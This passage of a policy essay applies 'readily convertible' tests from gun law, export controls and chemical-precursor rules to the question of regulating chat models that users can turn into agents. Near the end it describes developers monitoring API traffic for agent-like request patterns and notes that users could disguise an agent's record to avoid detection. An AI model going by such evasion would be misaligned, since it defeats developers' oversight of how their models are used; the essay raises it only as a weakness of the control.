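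The Supreme Court did not rule on vagueness, but two justices in the majority disagreed about how serious it was. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that "the line is not entirely clear", although violations can lead to prison. He was partly reassured that the government can punish licensing, record-keeping and serial-number violations only if the seller knew the conduct was unlawful, but the background-check provision lacks that protection. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the worry was unfounded because a manufacturer in doubt can submit its product to ATF for classification before selling it.

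Neither safeguard satisfied Reed O'Connor, the Texas district judge who had struck down the rule in 2023. The case returned to him as *Defense Distributed v. Blanche*, and in April 2026 the challengers asked him for judgment without a trial, according to the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Motion in Case Challenging ATF's Frame and Receiver Rule* (2026). In August he held both definitions unconstitutional. Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional* reports that O'Connor found the rule vague because its eight factors are not a complete list, it sets no threshold for weighing them, and the test comes down to "guesswork and intuition".

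O'Connor also found that the rule violated the Second Amendment right to bear arms. The government had pointed to colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. According to TechSpot's report on the ruling (2026), he rejected the comparison because those laws dealt with explosions and defective products, whereas the ATF rule is meant to help police trace guns and keep them from people barred from owning them.

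His injunction protects only Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's present and future members, and it covers four named products or product lines. It left the rule in force for everyone else. The gun-control group Everytown Law said it expected an appeal.

The duties that the definition triggers are also in some doubt. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *United States v. Deare* (2026) that the Second Amendment covers gun sales. It sent a challenge to the federal licensing requirement for dealers back to the trial court.

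An AI company could not invoke the right to bear arms, but it could make the vagueness argument. Any federal law that punishes people has to give them fair notice of what it forbids, and if Congress or an agency used a list of unweighted factors for AI models, a company could challenge it on the same grounds. One conservative trial judge's view may not survive on appeal, because courts have long tolerated "readily" elsewhere. Still, a drafter could easily reduce the risk by adding a named example or a measured threshold.

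### The eight factors applied to a chat model

Suppose Congress restricted agents and any AI model that someone may readily convert into one. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, is a reasonable test case. In the free harness mini-SWE-agent, it completed 79% of the software repairs in Liu and Han's larger set. Suppose also that its publisher offered it only for chat.

The harness already exists, so the converter only has to download, install and configure it. For somebody who has the model running, that probably takes less than the hour needed to convert a starter gun. The time factor can therefore be applied to AI models, but it hardly distinguishes one from another, because the same harness works with all of them. It also understates the effect of a conversion, because a person who has set up one agent can copy it, whereas completing ten gun kits at 21 minutes each takes three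 and a half hours.

Ease is harder to apply to AI systems, because a gun either fires or doesn't, while agents vary in competence. A weak model is as easy to put in a loop as a strong one. A regulator therefore can't decide whether conversion is easy until the law states what the resulting agent must be able to do. The regulator could then copy ATF's experiment by giving a first-time user the model and public instructions, and timing how long it takes them to produce an agent that meets that requirement.

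The expertise factor also applies well to AI, though the product itself can supply part of the skill needed to convert it, which has no parallel in gun law. ATF's tester learned from videos, but someone converting a chat model can ask the model for help. A model that can repair software can also explain how to install a harness, or write the hundred lines of code itself. As models improve, they supply more of the skill needed for conversion.

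Equipment limits who can run a model, but it adds little about how easily they can convert it into an agent. At the common size of two bytes each, 27 billion weights fill 54 gigabytes, which is more memory than most home computers have, although users can compress them. Running the model as an agent takes little more hardware than chatting with it on the same machine. Someone who already runs the model therefore has the equipment to convert it, whereas the buyer of a gun kit still needs tools to finish the gun.

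Parts availability may be the most useful of the eight factors. In a gun kit, the unfinished part is the frame, which is hard to make from scratch and which the law specifically regulates. The hardest part of an AI agent, the model, is already finished, and the other parts are free. Those parts are enough for an agent that edits files on its owner's computer, but an agent that sends email or buys things also needs accounts that other companies can refuse or close. The same model could therefore be readily convertible into one kind of agent but not another, and a statute could account for that difference.

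The rule defines expense as the cost of finishing the gun, which would not include ammunition. Turning a model into an agent costs almost nothing, but running the agent costs money, especially for someone who wants thousands working at once. A rule that copied this factor literally would ignore the running cost.

Scope has no clear meaning here, because it measures how much of the object has to change, and the weights do not change at all. One could conclude either that every model is as convertible as anything can be, or that nobody has converted anything, since the converter only added a program alongside the model. The same problem arises in a milder form in gun law, with pistols that fire automatically once their owner adds a part.

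Feasibility also becomes mostly irrelevant. A careless buyer can ruin a frame, but a failed attempt to add a harness leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the converter can try again as many times as they like. The factor would matter only if a developer had designed the model to break when run in a loop.

### The missing "weapon"

Under the Gun Control Act, these factors matter only if there is first a "weapon." ATF accepts that it therefore cannot regulate industrial tools or toys that use an explosive to drive a projectile, so the "readily" test only has to distinguish among instruments of combat.

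An AI statute would need a noun that limited its scope in the same way. "AI model" is too broad, because it covers every spam filter and translation system and leaves "readily" as the only limit. "Agent" is too narrow, because a regulator would have to show that a chat model is already an agent, though an unfinished one. Gorsuch's argument from artifact nouns depends on an obvious intended function, and a box of pistol parts has only one. A chat model is useful as sold, and most people would call it a finished product. It resembles the AR-15 more than the Polymer80 kit, because the model and the rifle are both complete, popular and lawful products that an owner could turn into something else.

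The answer could depend on how a company builds and sells a model. A developer that trains a model on thousands of agent runs and advertises it for that work is selling something much like the unassembled IKEA table. But if coverage depends on advertising, a seller can avoid it by calling the same model a chat assistant. The model's training history is better evidence because the seller can't change it afterwards, though outsiders may find it hard to inspect.

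Congress dealt with the starter gun more directly, by naming it in the statute. A legislature could do the same for a described class of chat models, which would settle whether the statute's noun covers them and give courts a standard for judging "readily". But the standard would need regular revision, because in the same free harness, Qwen3.8-27B already repairs software at least as well as a leading commercial model did in July 2025.

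## Pistols and blank-firing guns: restricting the product, the part or the person who converts it

An ordinary semi-automatic pistol is a finished product, like a chat model and unlike a gun kit. It fires one shot per trigger pull, but a small added device makes some pistols fire continuously while the shooter holds the trigger down. A blank-firing gun is also a finished product, and it only makes a noise unless someone alters it to fire bullets. Lawmakers who want to stop these conversions can restrict the product, the added part or the person who does the converting.

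### A part that counts as a machine gun

American law treats a conversion part as severely as the finished weapon. The federal definition of a machine gun includes "any part designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into one. A conversion device, commonly called a switch, is therefore legally a machine gun even if its owner has no pistol to attach it to. California's criminal code uses the same words and makes possession a felony, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025), an analysis of a bill on convertible pistols.

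The words "solely and exclusively" protect people who make or own springs, screws and other parts with ordinary uses. Two further clauses are broader. A combination of parts counts if somebody designed and intended it for conversion, even if it has other uses. Any set of parts from which a machine gun can be assembled also counts if one person has them all.

The clause on single parts dates from 1986, but it has not kept switches scarce. Federal agents recovered 814 conversion devices between 2012 and 2016 and 5,454 between 2017 and 2021, according to the legal research site beSpacific's summary of an ATF report. Part of that rise may reflect agents searching harder, and nobody knows how many switches there would have been without the ban. In *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California*, Everytown, the gun-control group that sponsored the California bill, argues that banning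 the part is not enough because a switch is small and people can now make one on a 3D printer.

### California restricts the pistol

California's AB 1127, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on July 1, 2026. It forbids licensed dealers to sell any "semiautomatic machinegun-convertible pistol". Such a pistol has a cruciform trigger bar, a cross-shaped part found in Glocks and similar pistols. It can also be readily converted into a machine gun just by attaching a switch, by hand or with common household tools, without further engineering or machining.

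The word "readily" matters much less here than in ATF's eight-factor rule on gun kits, because an inspector can look for the trigger bar. The bill takes its definition of household tools from the California Code of Regulations' *Definition of Key Terms*, which covers the testing of gun locks. That regulation is a closed list of tools with sizes, such as a 16-ounce hammer and a 10-inch crescent wrench. A closed list is precise but becomes outdated. For example, the cordless drill on this one runs at 9.6 volts, less than many drills now sold for home use.

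The legislature also anticipated token fixes, so moulding a piece of plastic into the pistol's frame does not exempt it. A pistol is exempt if its trigger bar has a different shape and is shielded from the switch.

AB 1127 mainly affects dealers. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) lists a fine of up to $1,000 for a first offence, a fine of up to $5,000 and a possible licence suspension for a second, and a misdemeanour conviction and loss of the licence for a third. Owners can keep their pistols, police can still buy them, and dealers can sell stock they acquired before 2026.

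Makers can return to the market by changing the design, but California's handgun roster, which lists the models that dealers may sell, made this harder. Gun Owners of California, which opposed the bill, told legislators that newer Glocks were already designed to be incompatible with switches but that the roster kept them out of shops. Older models can stay on the roster without two safety features that new ones must have, so a maker that altered an old pistol risked having to add both. A late amendment lets a maker that changes only the features that made a pistol convertible have it retested without the two safety features, if it submits the pistol before January 2027. In *FPC Moves to Block California’s Glock Ban*, from August 2026, the Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group, still described the ban as covering nearly every Glock on the market. If that is right, redesign had not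 yet taken many models outside the definition.

Gun-rights groups first sued in October 2025. The parties jointly ended that case in April 2026, and the groups are now challenging the law in *Renna v. Bonta*. The federal government sued on the day the law took effect. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in the US Justice Department's *Justice Department Sues California to Halt Glock Ban* that a state cannot ban the country's most popular type of handgun. That month, a judge refused to halt the law, as Edwards (2026) reported in *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion* for the gun-rights site Bearing Arms.

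California argues that the law governs only which models shops may sell and does not stop anyone from possessing or carrying a handgun. Edwards replies in *California AG Again Claims Second Amendment 'Not Implicated' by Glock Ban* that a right to keep arms is worth little to most people without a right to acquire them.

On September 30, 2026, Judge Kari Dooley blocked a similar law in Connecticut, in a suit by Glock and the industry's trade association (Hutchison, 2026, *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*). The law exempted pistols made before October 1. Dooley wrote that the state had not adequately explained why a pistol made on September 30 needed no regulation when an identical one made a day later was too dangerous to sell freely. Legislatures have practical reasons to exempt existing stock, but doing so weakens the claim that the product is dangerous. California's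 exemption for older stock could meet the same objection.

### Answering for other people's crimes

Gun makers and their allies object that such laws hold them responsible for other people's crimes. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, called it a "ridiculous premise" to ban a pistol because some people may break existing laws by converting it. State senator Kelly Seyarto similarly argued in a *Veto Request* (2025) to Newsom that conversion was already illegal and that the bill would instead ban future sales of a lawful product.

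Congress accepted a version of this objection in 2005, when it barred most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over other people's criminal misuse of their products. But it left an exception for companies that cause the harm by knowingly violating a law on selling or marketing guns. California has tried to use that exception. A 2022 law requires gun companies to maintain "reasonable controls" against misuse, and AB 1127 adds controls that prevent people from installing and using switches.

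When a victim of a converted pistol sues its maker, the court presumes that the maker lacked reasonable controls if it created a foreseeable risk of the harm and such controls could have prevented or substantially reduced that harm. The maker then has to prove that it had them. Legally, the company is liable for its own carelessness rather than for the shooter's crime, though the financial effect may be similar.

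The carelessness argument works only if a safer design was available. The bill's author said that most handgun designs do not have the flaw, and Vet Voice Foundation, a veterans' group, said that Glock had known about it for years without fixing it. The argument works well for pistols because a buyer can get much the same gun without the vulnerable part. Gun Owners of California objected that nearly all semi-automatic pistols could theoretically count as convertible, but the definition covers only those with a cruciform trigger bar. A greater weakness may be that the definition would miss other designs if somebody invented an equally simple switch for them.

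### Britain tests the gun

British law tests how easily an imitation firearm can be converted, rather than naming a component. The Sentencing Council's *Imitation convertible* sets out the two conditions that make an imitation firearm "readily convertible" under the Firearms Act 1982. The conversion must require no special skill in building or adapting firearms, and no tools beyond those in common use by people doing construction and maintenance in their own homes.

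Unlike ATF's eight factors, these conditions require no weighing, and time and cost are irrelevant. A conversion would count even if it took a week, as long as it needed only household tools and no gunsmithing skill. A ten-minute conversion that required a factory machine would not count.

The test can also exclude guns that American law covers. Congress named the starter gun in its definition of a firearm, but in *R v William Bewley* (2012) the Court of Appeal held that one starting pistol was not a prohibited firearm because converting it took special skill or uncommon tools.

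In 2025, police applied the test to a whole class of products, top-venting blank-firing guns. Adults in Britain can buy these without a licence unless they are readily convertible. Criminals were converting them, and police had recovered 800 converted guns since 2021, according to Police Professional's *Amnesty for blank firing guns popular with organised criminals*. In one year, people fired converted blank-firers in 64 incidents and guns originally made to be lethal in 42. The National Crime Agency and police tested models from four Turkish brands (Retay, Ekol, Ceonic and Blow) and found all four readily convertible.

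Parliament did not have to act, because the tests had shown that these guns already fell within existing law (Lancashire Police, 2025). Anyone who kept one after a four-week amnesty in February 2025 risked up to ten years in prison. Owners in England and Wales handed in 2,962, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Nearly 3,000 top venting blank firers handed during national gun amnesty*. That figure does not show how many guns criminals kept or whether shootings fell.

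At the end of 2025 the authorities applied the same finding to five models from another maker, Bruni, and a second amnesty followed in February 2026. The Association of British Theatre Technicians warned its members in *Significant change to legislation around blank firearms* that the exemption for theatres did not cover any of these guns, so stage companies lost props they had bought lawfully.

A legal product can turn out to be illegal without any change to the product or the statute, which is hard on owners. The 1982 Act partly protects them by giving an accused person a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that the gun was readily convertible. This defence becomes much harder to use once police have publicly named the brands.

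### The EU sets a standard for the maker

EU law applies the restriction earlier, to the gun's design. Member states must ensure that alarm and signal weapons, the EU's term for guns that fire only blanks, irritants or flares, cannot be converted to fire bullets, and must classify any that can be as firearms. Read literally, "capable of being converted" could cover almost any metal tube, given enough work, so makers needed to know what would satisfy the rule.

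The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Directive (EU) 2019/69* (2019) sets technical specifications for blank-firing guns. Among other things, nobody should be able to convert the device with ordinary tools, and its essential components must not fit a real firearm. To avoid being treated as a firearm, a device must meet the specifications "at all times", not only on the day of sale.

A maker can design to this standard before producing anything, whereas the British test specifies only the result to avoid. But a detailed standard is based on the conversion methods its drafters knew about, so a gun might meet every specific requirement and still have a weakness that someone discovers later. The general ban on conversion with ordinary tools covers that case, but it leaves the maker about as uncertain as in Britain.

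### Model, harness and deployer

In AI, the model corresponds to the pistol, the harness to the switch, and the deployer to the person who converts the gun. The deployer is the person or firm that puts the agent into use.

A harness is a poor target for a ban, even though banning it would leave chat models unaffected. Congress could ban parts made "solely and exclusively" for conversion without affecting anyone else, because a switch has no other use. A harness only sends text, runs commands and repeats, and programmers do each of those things for many other purposes. Even a harness that requires a person's approval before every command may need only one changed setting to run commands without it.

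A broader ban would cover too many people. If a law copied the clause on sets of parts, it would apply to anyone who had both a model and the means to write a harness for it. That would include nearly everyone who runs a capable model on their own computer, because the model can write the hundred-line harness itself.

Restrictions on harnesses would also be harder to enforce than restrictions on switches. Police can seize a switch, and a person who prints one needs a printer and plastic, but someone who loses a harness can download or write another in minutes. Banning only the elaborate commercial products would not help much either, since Liu and Han found that mini-SWE-agent repaired software about as well as Claude Code with most models.

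Since 2017, British law has made it an offence to possess any article, however ordinary, that can convert an imitation firearm into a real one, if the owner intends to use it for that purpose. A similar offence for harnesses would spare programmers without unlawful intent, but it would restrict the person rather than the part.

The accounts and API keys that an agent needs are closer to a useful point of control than the harness is, because the companies that issue them can revoke them. This is true at least for agents that have to act outside their owner's computer.

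A law regulating the model itself could, like AB 1127, name a design feature. The nearest equivalent to the cruciform trigger bar is probably training on agent tasks, which a developer chooses to do and could document. But the argument that a safer design was available is much weaker for AI models. Most handguns lack the vulnerable trigger bar, whereas developers now train their leading models to act as agents, and much of that training also improves the programming help that chat users want. A ban on the feature could cover most of the best models on the market.

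Adapted to AI, the British test would cover a model that someone could turn into an agent without special skill in building agents and with only the software and equipment that ordinary computer users have. It would not need to name a particular feature. Almost any language model would meet those conditions, so this test, like the "readily" factors, would work only if it specified how competent the resulting agent must be. It would also become stricter without amendment as AI coding assistants came into common use.

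An EU-style standard would suit developers best, because they could build to it, but it requires known measures that stop an ordinary person from converting the product. A regulator would also need a rule like California's against token fixes. For example, an instruction telling a model to refuse to write commands might be no better than the piece of moulded plastic if the customer can delete it.

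Any restriction on models also has to deal with copies already in circulation. British owners could hand in their guns at a police station, but nobody can collect every copy of an open-weight model. A legislature would probably have to exempt existing copies or accept that it could not enforce the law against them. It might then face a harder version of Judge Dooley's question, since a copy downloaded before the deadline is identical to one downloaded after it.

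The remaining option is to regulate the deployer. Rules for deployers can depend on what the agent does, which accounts it holds and whether a person approves its actions, none of which a regulator can learn by inspecting the model. The EU already places some duties on firms that modify AI systems. Recoveries of pistol switches rose nearly sevenfold while possessing one was a serious crime, but people who convert pistols are mostly ready to break the law. Many AI deployers are identifiable businesses with something to lose, so rules should work reasonably well against careless firms. They would do less to stop someone who downloads a model to commit fraud, and would mostly let prosecutors add a charge after an arrest.

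## Export controls: designed for, capable of, or locked until activated

Export law applies before a product leaves the country, so the seller must work out what a foreign buyer could do with it. Governments list "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses, and a company needs a licence to send a listed item to many destinations. The national lists share much of their wording. About 40 states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. They last revised their common list in December 2025, and each state implements it separately, according to the Arrangement's *Control Lists*. The EU's list also reflects agreements on missiles, nuclear goods, and chemical and biological weapons.

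Most entries describe an item by its measurements. One American entry covers valves of at least 5 millimetres with a bellows seal and a body made from, or lined with, certain metals. An exporter can tell whether a valve is covered by measuring it and checking its materials certificate.

A few entries measure ease of conversion in the same way. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) covers towed hydrophone arrays, cables of underwater microphones that a ship pulls behind it. An array is on the list if it can work deeper than 35 metres or is "able to be modified" to do so. The list defines an array as modifiable if it has spare wiring exceeding 10% of its wires, blocks for adjusting the spacing of the microphones, or certain kinds of depth limiter, such as an adjustable one. An inspector can check for these physical features without estimating how long a conversion would take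 or who might do it.

The definition works because converting an array depends on something the maker left inside it. A language model can be converted into an agent without any such built-in feature, because a harness works on the model's ordinary text output.

### A fuel pump, caught and released

An aircraft has thousands of parts, too many to list with measurements, so the US Export Administration Regulations cover many of them with the phrase "specially designed". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the regulations, applies a definition that first covers a broad range of items and then excludes some of them.

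The definition covers any item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that an entry describes. An item isn't covered just because it could be misused. A garage door opener sends a coded signal, as some detonating equipment does, but under the regulations its short range and simple coding keep it out of the entry for that equipment. Parts, accessories and software meet the definition much more easily, because they only need to be for use in or with a listed item.

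Six exceptions then release parts and software. Some are simple, such as the one for screws, springs and other small hardware. Others depend on what other products use the part or why the maker developed it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) gives the example of a fuel pump from a civil aircraft that is in production and subject only to the lowest level of control. The maker alters the pump for a military aircraft. The definition of "specially designed" covers the altered pump because it is a part for use in a listed aircraft. But if the maker changed its shape only to make it fit, and it pumps exactly as before, the regulations treat it as equivalent to the civil pump and release it from the definition. If the maker also used stronger materials so that the pump could work at a higher pressure, this exception does not apply.

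Exporters normally classify their own products. A company that thinks the definition unfairly covers a part can ask the government to review it, and the part is excluded if the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all agree.

The evidence a company needs depends on which exception it claims. For the fuel pump, the company compares two products, and the original purpose of the design doesn't matter. For a part that the maker developed for both listed and unlisted products, or for general use, the company can claim the exception only if it has documents from the time of development, such as design concepts, marketing plans, patent applications or contracts.

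This gives manufacturers an obvious way to design around the control. A company that plans a civil use from the start and keeps records of it can have its part released even if most buyers turn out to be military, because market share doesn't count. This isn't necessarily evasion, since a part in ordinary civil use is hard to keep from anyone and controlling it achieves little.

A convertibility test for AI would fail for the same reason. Suppose a law listed certain agents and any software specially designed for them. The definition would cover a model that powered such an agent. But if the developer also sold the same model in an unlisted chat product, the exception that exempted the fuel pump would also exempt the model. "Specially designed" covers parts peculiar to the restricted product, but a convertible chat product is a problem because it contains the same model as the agent.

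### What a missile could do

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), under which a group of states coordinates its missile exports, uses several terms, each broader than the one before. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines each with an example. The last column of this table applies the terms to language models, with agents in place of missiles.

| Term | What it covers | The annex's example | Language models it would cover |
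|---|---|---|---|
| "Specially designed" | Items with unique properties for a set purpose | Missile equipment that has no other use | Almost none, since a model that can act can also chat |
| "Designed or modified" | Items made fit for a purpose, even if they have other uses | A titanium-coated pump designed for a missile, which can also carry other corrosive fluids | Models trained on agent tasks |
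| "Usable in" or "capable of" | Items suitable for a purpose, even if nobody adapted them for it | Any military-specification memory circuit, which could work in a guidance system | Nearly every competent model |

"Specially designed" is far narrower here than in the American regulations, where a part can qualify despite having other uses. A legislature that borrowed the phrase for AI would have to say which definition it meant. "Designed or modified" looks the most useful of the three for AI, because it fits a model that a developer trained to act and then sold for chat. But it would cover most of the leading models, as would a ban on the training itself.

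For whole missiles, the annex uses "capable of" with numerical thresholds. Its most sensitive group, Category I, includes any rocket or drone capable of carrying a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The annex requires range to be calculated assuming full tanks, no wind and, for a rocket, the trajectory that takes it furthest. The calculation ignores operational restrictions and the limits of data links, so a seller can't avoid the rule by promising that nobody will fly the missile beyond 250 km.

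Governments also have to consider that a missile can carry less and fly further. Take an invented rocket that weighs 1,200 kg empty, holds 1,950 kg of propellant and expels its exhaust at 2,300 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance, gravity during the burn and the curvature of the Earth, two formulas give its greatest range:

- final speed = 2,300 × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after the burn)
- range = (final speed)² ÷ 9.81

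With a payload of 800 kg, the rocket weighs 3,950 kg at launch and 2,000 kg after the burn, and reaches 1,565 metres per second. It flies about 250 km with that payload, about 315 km with 500 kg, and about 374 km with 300 kg. A brochure that listed only the 800 kg figure would show a range below the limit, and one that listed only the 300 kg figure would show a payload below the limit, but the rocket belongs in Category I in either case.

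MTCR members do not make licensing decisions as a group, so each government applies the annex itself. The relevant evidence is the missile's design, including its weight, fuel capacity and engine performance.

A maker who wants to stay below the Category I threshold therefore has to build a less capable missile. If the invented rocket had smaller tanks that held 70 kg less propellant, it would carry 500 kg only 299 km and fall outside Category I. Partly filling the original tanks would not help. The smaller rocket would still be on the list, in the less sensitive Category II, because it could fly more than 300 km with a lighter payload.

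AI models allow a similar trade-off between spending and success. Claude 4, for example, repaired more software when Anthropic ran several attempts at each problem. A seller could advertise the result from a single, cheaper attempt. A regulator following the missile rule would test the model with a large budget and the best available harness, and would ignore any usage limits in the seller's terms.

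However, an engineer can calculate a rocket's maximum range from a few physical quantities, while a regulator would have no formula for the most a model can do. A test may underestimate it, because someone may write a better harness afterward.

### Chips built to a number

Chipmakers have shown how quickly a seller can design a product to stay below a threshold. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued controls on advanced chips that both reached a threshold for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then sold China the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same processing performance but a data-exchange rate of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 the bureau dropped the data-exchange threshold.

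The buyer of an A800 didn't have to convert it, because the lawful chip was already close to the restricted one. A capability threshold for AI models could fail in the same way if it relied on one benchmark, because a developer could keep a model's score below the threshold without reducing its other abilities.

Regulators sometimes want makers to design products to meet a numerical limit. The European Union's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) exempts some thermal cameras if they record no more than nine frames a second. Cameras that slow are worse at following fast movement, so their makers give up important capability to qualify, much more than the A800's maker did.

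### Encryption that nobody has switched on

Manufacturers often build one version of a product and sell keys that switch on extra functions. A router may ship with strong encryption that the buyer can't yet use. Export officials have to decide whether to treat the router as an encryption product.

The relevant entry, 5A002, covers many products that use encryption above a set strength to keep data confidential. Encryption used only for digital signatures, copy protection or a few other purposes doesn't count. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation*, the entry covers a product if its encryption is usable as it stands, has already been activated, or could be activated without a secure mechanism. If activation requires a secure mechanism, the product isn't covered until someone activates it.

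To meet the definition, the lock must come from the manufacturer and be uniquely bound to a single unit, or to one customer with several units. Digitally signed certificates and licence keys based on serial numbers can qualify, but a password that worked on every router of the same model would not.

Governments introduced this test in 2010 and later found that manufacturers could get around it. The original definition did not explicitly exclude some arrangements that defeated the purpose of the controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), which tightened the wording.

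An exporter could also try to send the locked router in one parcel and the key in another, so the lists cover the key too. The UK government includes software and technology that have the characteristics of a "cryptographic activation token". This works well against sellers who stop one step short of the restricted product, because the last step needs something that only the manufacturer can supply and the law also restricts.

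As with aircraft parts, the exporter makes the initial classification. When a company submits a product for review, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks for brochures, data sheets or technical specifications, and for any earlier classifications. A brochure can show that a router has encryption, but showing that the encryption is securely locked would take technical detail. Manufacturers can openly design around this entry by shipping the product locked, so the entry's effectiveness depends on how secure the lock is.

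The European Union exempts certain thermal cameras made for cars from export controls if they work only in the intended vehicle or an authorised test facility, and if an active mechanism disables them when they are removed. Another exemption covers sensors with a built-in limiter that the maker has deliberately designed so that removing it ruins the sensor. ATF would consider that kind of damage under feasibility, the last of its eight factors for gun kits.

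### Locking an AI model to approved accounts

A developer might sell API access to a chat model but let only approved accounts use its structured format for requesting operations. This formally resembles the encryption lock, because the developer provides the mechanism and ties it to one customer, who can't remove the check without access to the developer's servers.

The lock is strongest when the developer also carries out the model's actions, as OpenAI can for GPT-6 Astra, because the developer can refuse this service to unapproved accounts. Those accounts do not have the function until the developer grants it.

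Commands that run on the customer's own machine are harder to lock. An unapproved customer could use a harness such as mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't need the structured format. The developer can't prevent this by stopping the model from writing commands, because chat users also ask for them.

A lock that covered only the structured format would therefore fail the encryption test, because the customer could activate the function without the developer's mechanism. To enforce the lock, the developer would have to monitor how customers use the model. An agent resends its growing record of the job, often dozens of times in quick succession. The developer can look for this pattern and refuse suspicious requests, slow them down or close the account.

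This kind of supervision is less certain than a licence key. A programmer who pastes error messages into a chat produces a record much like an agent's, and someone trying to avoid detection can make an agent's record look more like the programmer's. The developer would sometimes block a customer who wasn't running an agent, or miss one who was. A law that accepted such a lock would need to specify how often it may fail, which the encryption rules never had to do.

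The law would also need to cover the approved account, as the British list covers the activation token, because an approved customer who lends out its API key gives the borrower access to the unlocked function. A borrower abroad also raises the question of whether remote access counts as an export, as did a June 2026 order against two Anthropic models.

Locking a function until it is activated doesn't work for downloaded weights. A developer could release an open-weight model with a chat program that refuses to run commands until the user enters a licence key, but the user could discard the program, keep the weights and download a harness that runs commands without a key. Under the encryption test, the ability to run commands is usable from the start, so the model would be covered no matter how secure the chat program was.

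The encryption rules accept a lock on a router even though its owner can install a free encryption program on a computer. The owner still gets no benefit from the encryption that the manufacturer locked, which is the valuable part of the router. By contrast, someone who adds a free harness to a "locked" model gets nearly all of the skill that the developer trained into it, because the lock protects only the chat program, which anyone can replace with a hundred lines of code.

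Export lists can also exempt the products that are hardest to lock. The MTCR annex doesn't control software "in the public domain", which it defines as software available without restrictions on further dissemination, even if copyrighted. Many open-weight models would probably meet that definition. A legislature that copied both rules would exempt models with good locks, because customers can't convert them, and many open-weight models, because they are already publicly available. The restriction would then fall mainly on API models with poor locks, even though their developers can still cut off a customer.

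## Chemical precursors: exemptions for products that are hard to convert

Chemical precursors are ingredients of drugs, explosives and chemical weapons, but most are also ordinary industrial goods. Governments therefore grade them by risk and exempt some of the mixtures that contain them. These exemptions cover products that are hard to convert, as export law's exemption for locked encryption does, but how hard a chemical product is to convert depends on how its maker mixed it.

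### Grading chemicals that industry needs

The industries that use drug precursors include pharmaceuticals, batteries, water treatment, food additives and fertilisers, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would replace the EU's two drug precursor regulations. About 4,000 firms held a licence or registration to trade in these chemicals in 2023. The total number of traders is higher because some sellers of the less restricted products don't have to register. A general ban would therefore hurt thousands of lawful businesses.

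The current EU rules put precursor chemicals in four categories. Category 1 contains those that form the core of a drug's molecule, so nobody can make the drug without them. Anyone who trades in them needs a licence, must secure the premises and may sell only to customers who also have a licence. Category 2 contains less sensitive chemicals, and Category 3 contains bulk chemicals used to make drugs but also widely used for lawful purposes. Category 4, which applies only to trade with countries outside the EU, covers medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine.

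A chemical's category thus depends on how much both illicit drug makers and lawful users need it. ATF's eight factors for gun kits cover only the work of conversion, not the burden on lawful users. That burden matters much more for a chat model than for a gun kit.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also grades chemicals both by how close they are to becoming a weapon and by how much lawful use they have. The *Annex on Chemicals* from the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the treaty, sets out guidelines for three schedules. One reason to put a precursor in Schedule 1, the strictest, is that it can be used in the "final single technological stage" of making a chemical weapon agent on that schedule. This stage counts whether it takes place in a factory or inside a munition, so a state can't avoid the schedule by leaving the last step until the weapon is in use. The guidelines also consider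 whether the chemical has little or no lawful use. A precursor that industry produces in large commercial quantities is more likely to go in Schedule 3.

A chat model is one stage away from being an agent, and customers can complete that stage themselves. On that criterion alone, it would belong in the strictest schedule, along with almost every other competent language model. Its lawful uses would move it towards Schedule 3, where the controls are lighter. If a legislature copied only the treaty's wording about the final stage, its law would cover too much, because it would omit the part of the treaty that limits that wording.

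The schedules list the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The convention defines chemical weapons separately, by purpose, so an unlisted chemical is still a weapon if somebody intends to poison people with it. The schedules can therefore stay fairly short without permitting weapons made from other chemicals.

### Tests for mixtures

The 1988 UN convention on drug trafficking controls listed chemicals but exempts some products that contain them. Article 12(14) exempts pharmaceutical preparations, along with other preparations made so that the listed substances "cannot be easily used or recovered by readily applicable means". The test covers both use and recovery because a drug maker might use a mixture as it is or extract the ingredient first.

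The article doesn't mention how much of the ingredient someone could recover. A draft from earlier in 1988 would have exempted mixtures that couldn't easily yield enough for significant illicit manufacture, but the final text omits those words. The main dispute about cold tablets in the United States later became whether a recoverable trace of the ingredient should count.

American law originally exempted all chemical mixtures. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) explained in the Federal Register (1998) that this exemption gave traffickers an unregulated source of the chemicals and was inconsistent with Article 12. Congress therefore amended the definition in 21 USC 802(39), and since then a mixture has been exempt only if the DEA exempts it by regulation.

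A manufacturer can qualify for an exemption in two ways. First, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exempt chemical mixtures* automatically exempts a mixture if the concentration of the listed chemical is no higher than the limit in a table. The exemption removes duties such as registration and record-keeping, but distributing the mixture illegally is still a crime.

The second way is to apply to the DEA. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption of chemical mixtures; application* sets two conditions, and the mixture must meet both:

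1. Its formulation means that nobody can easily use it to produce an illegal drug.
2. Nobody can readily recover the listed chemical from it.

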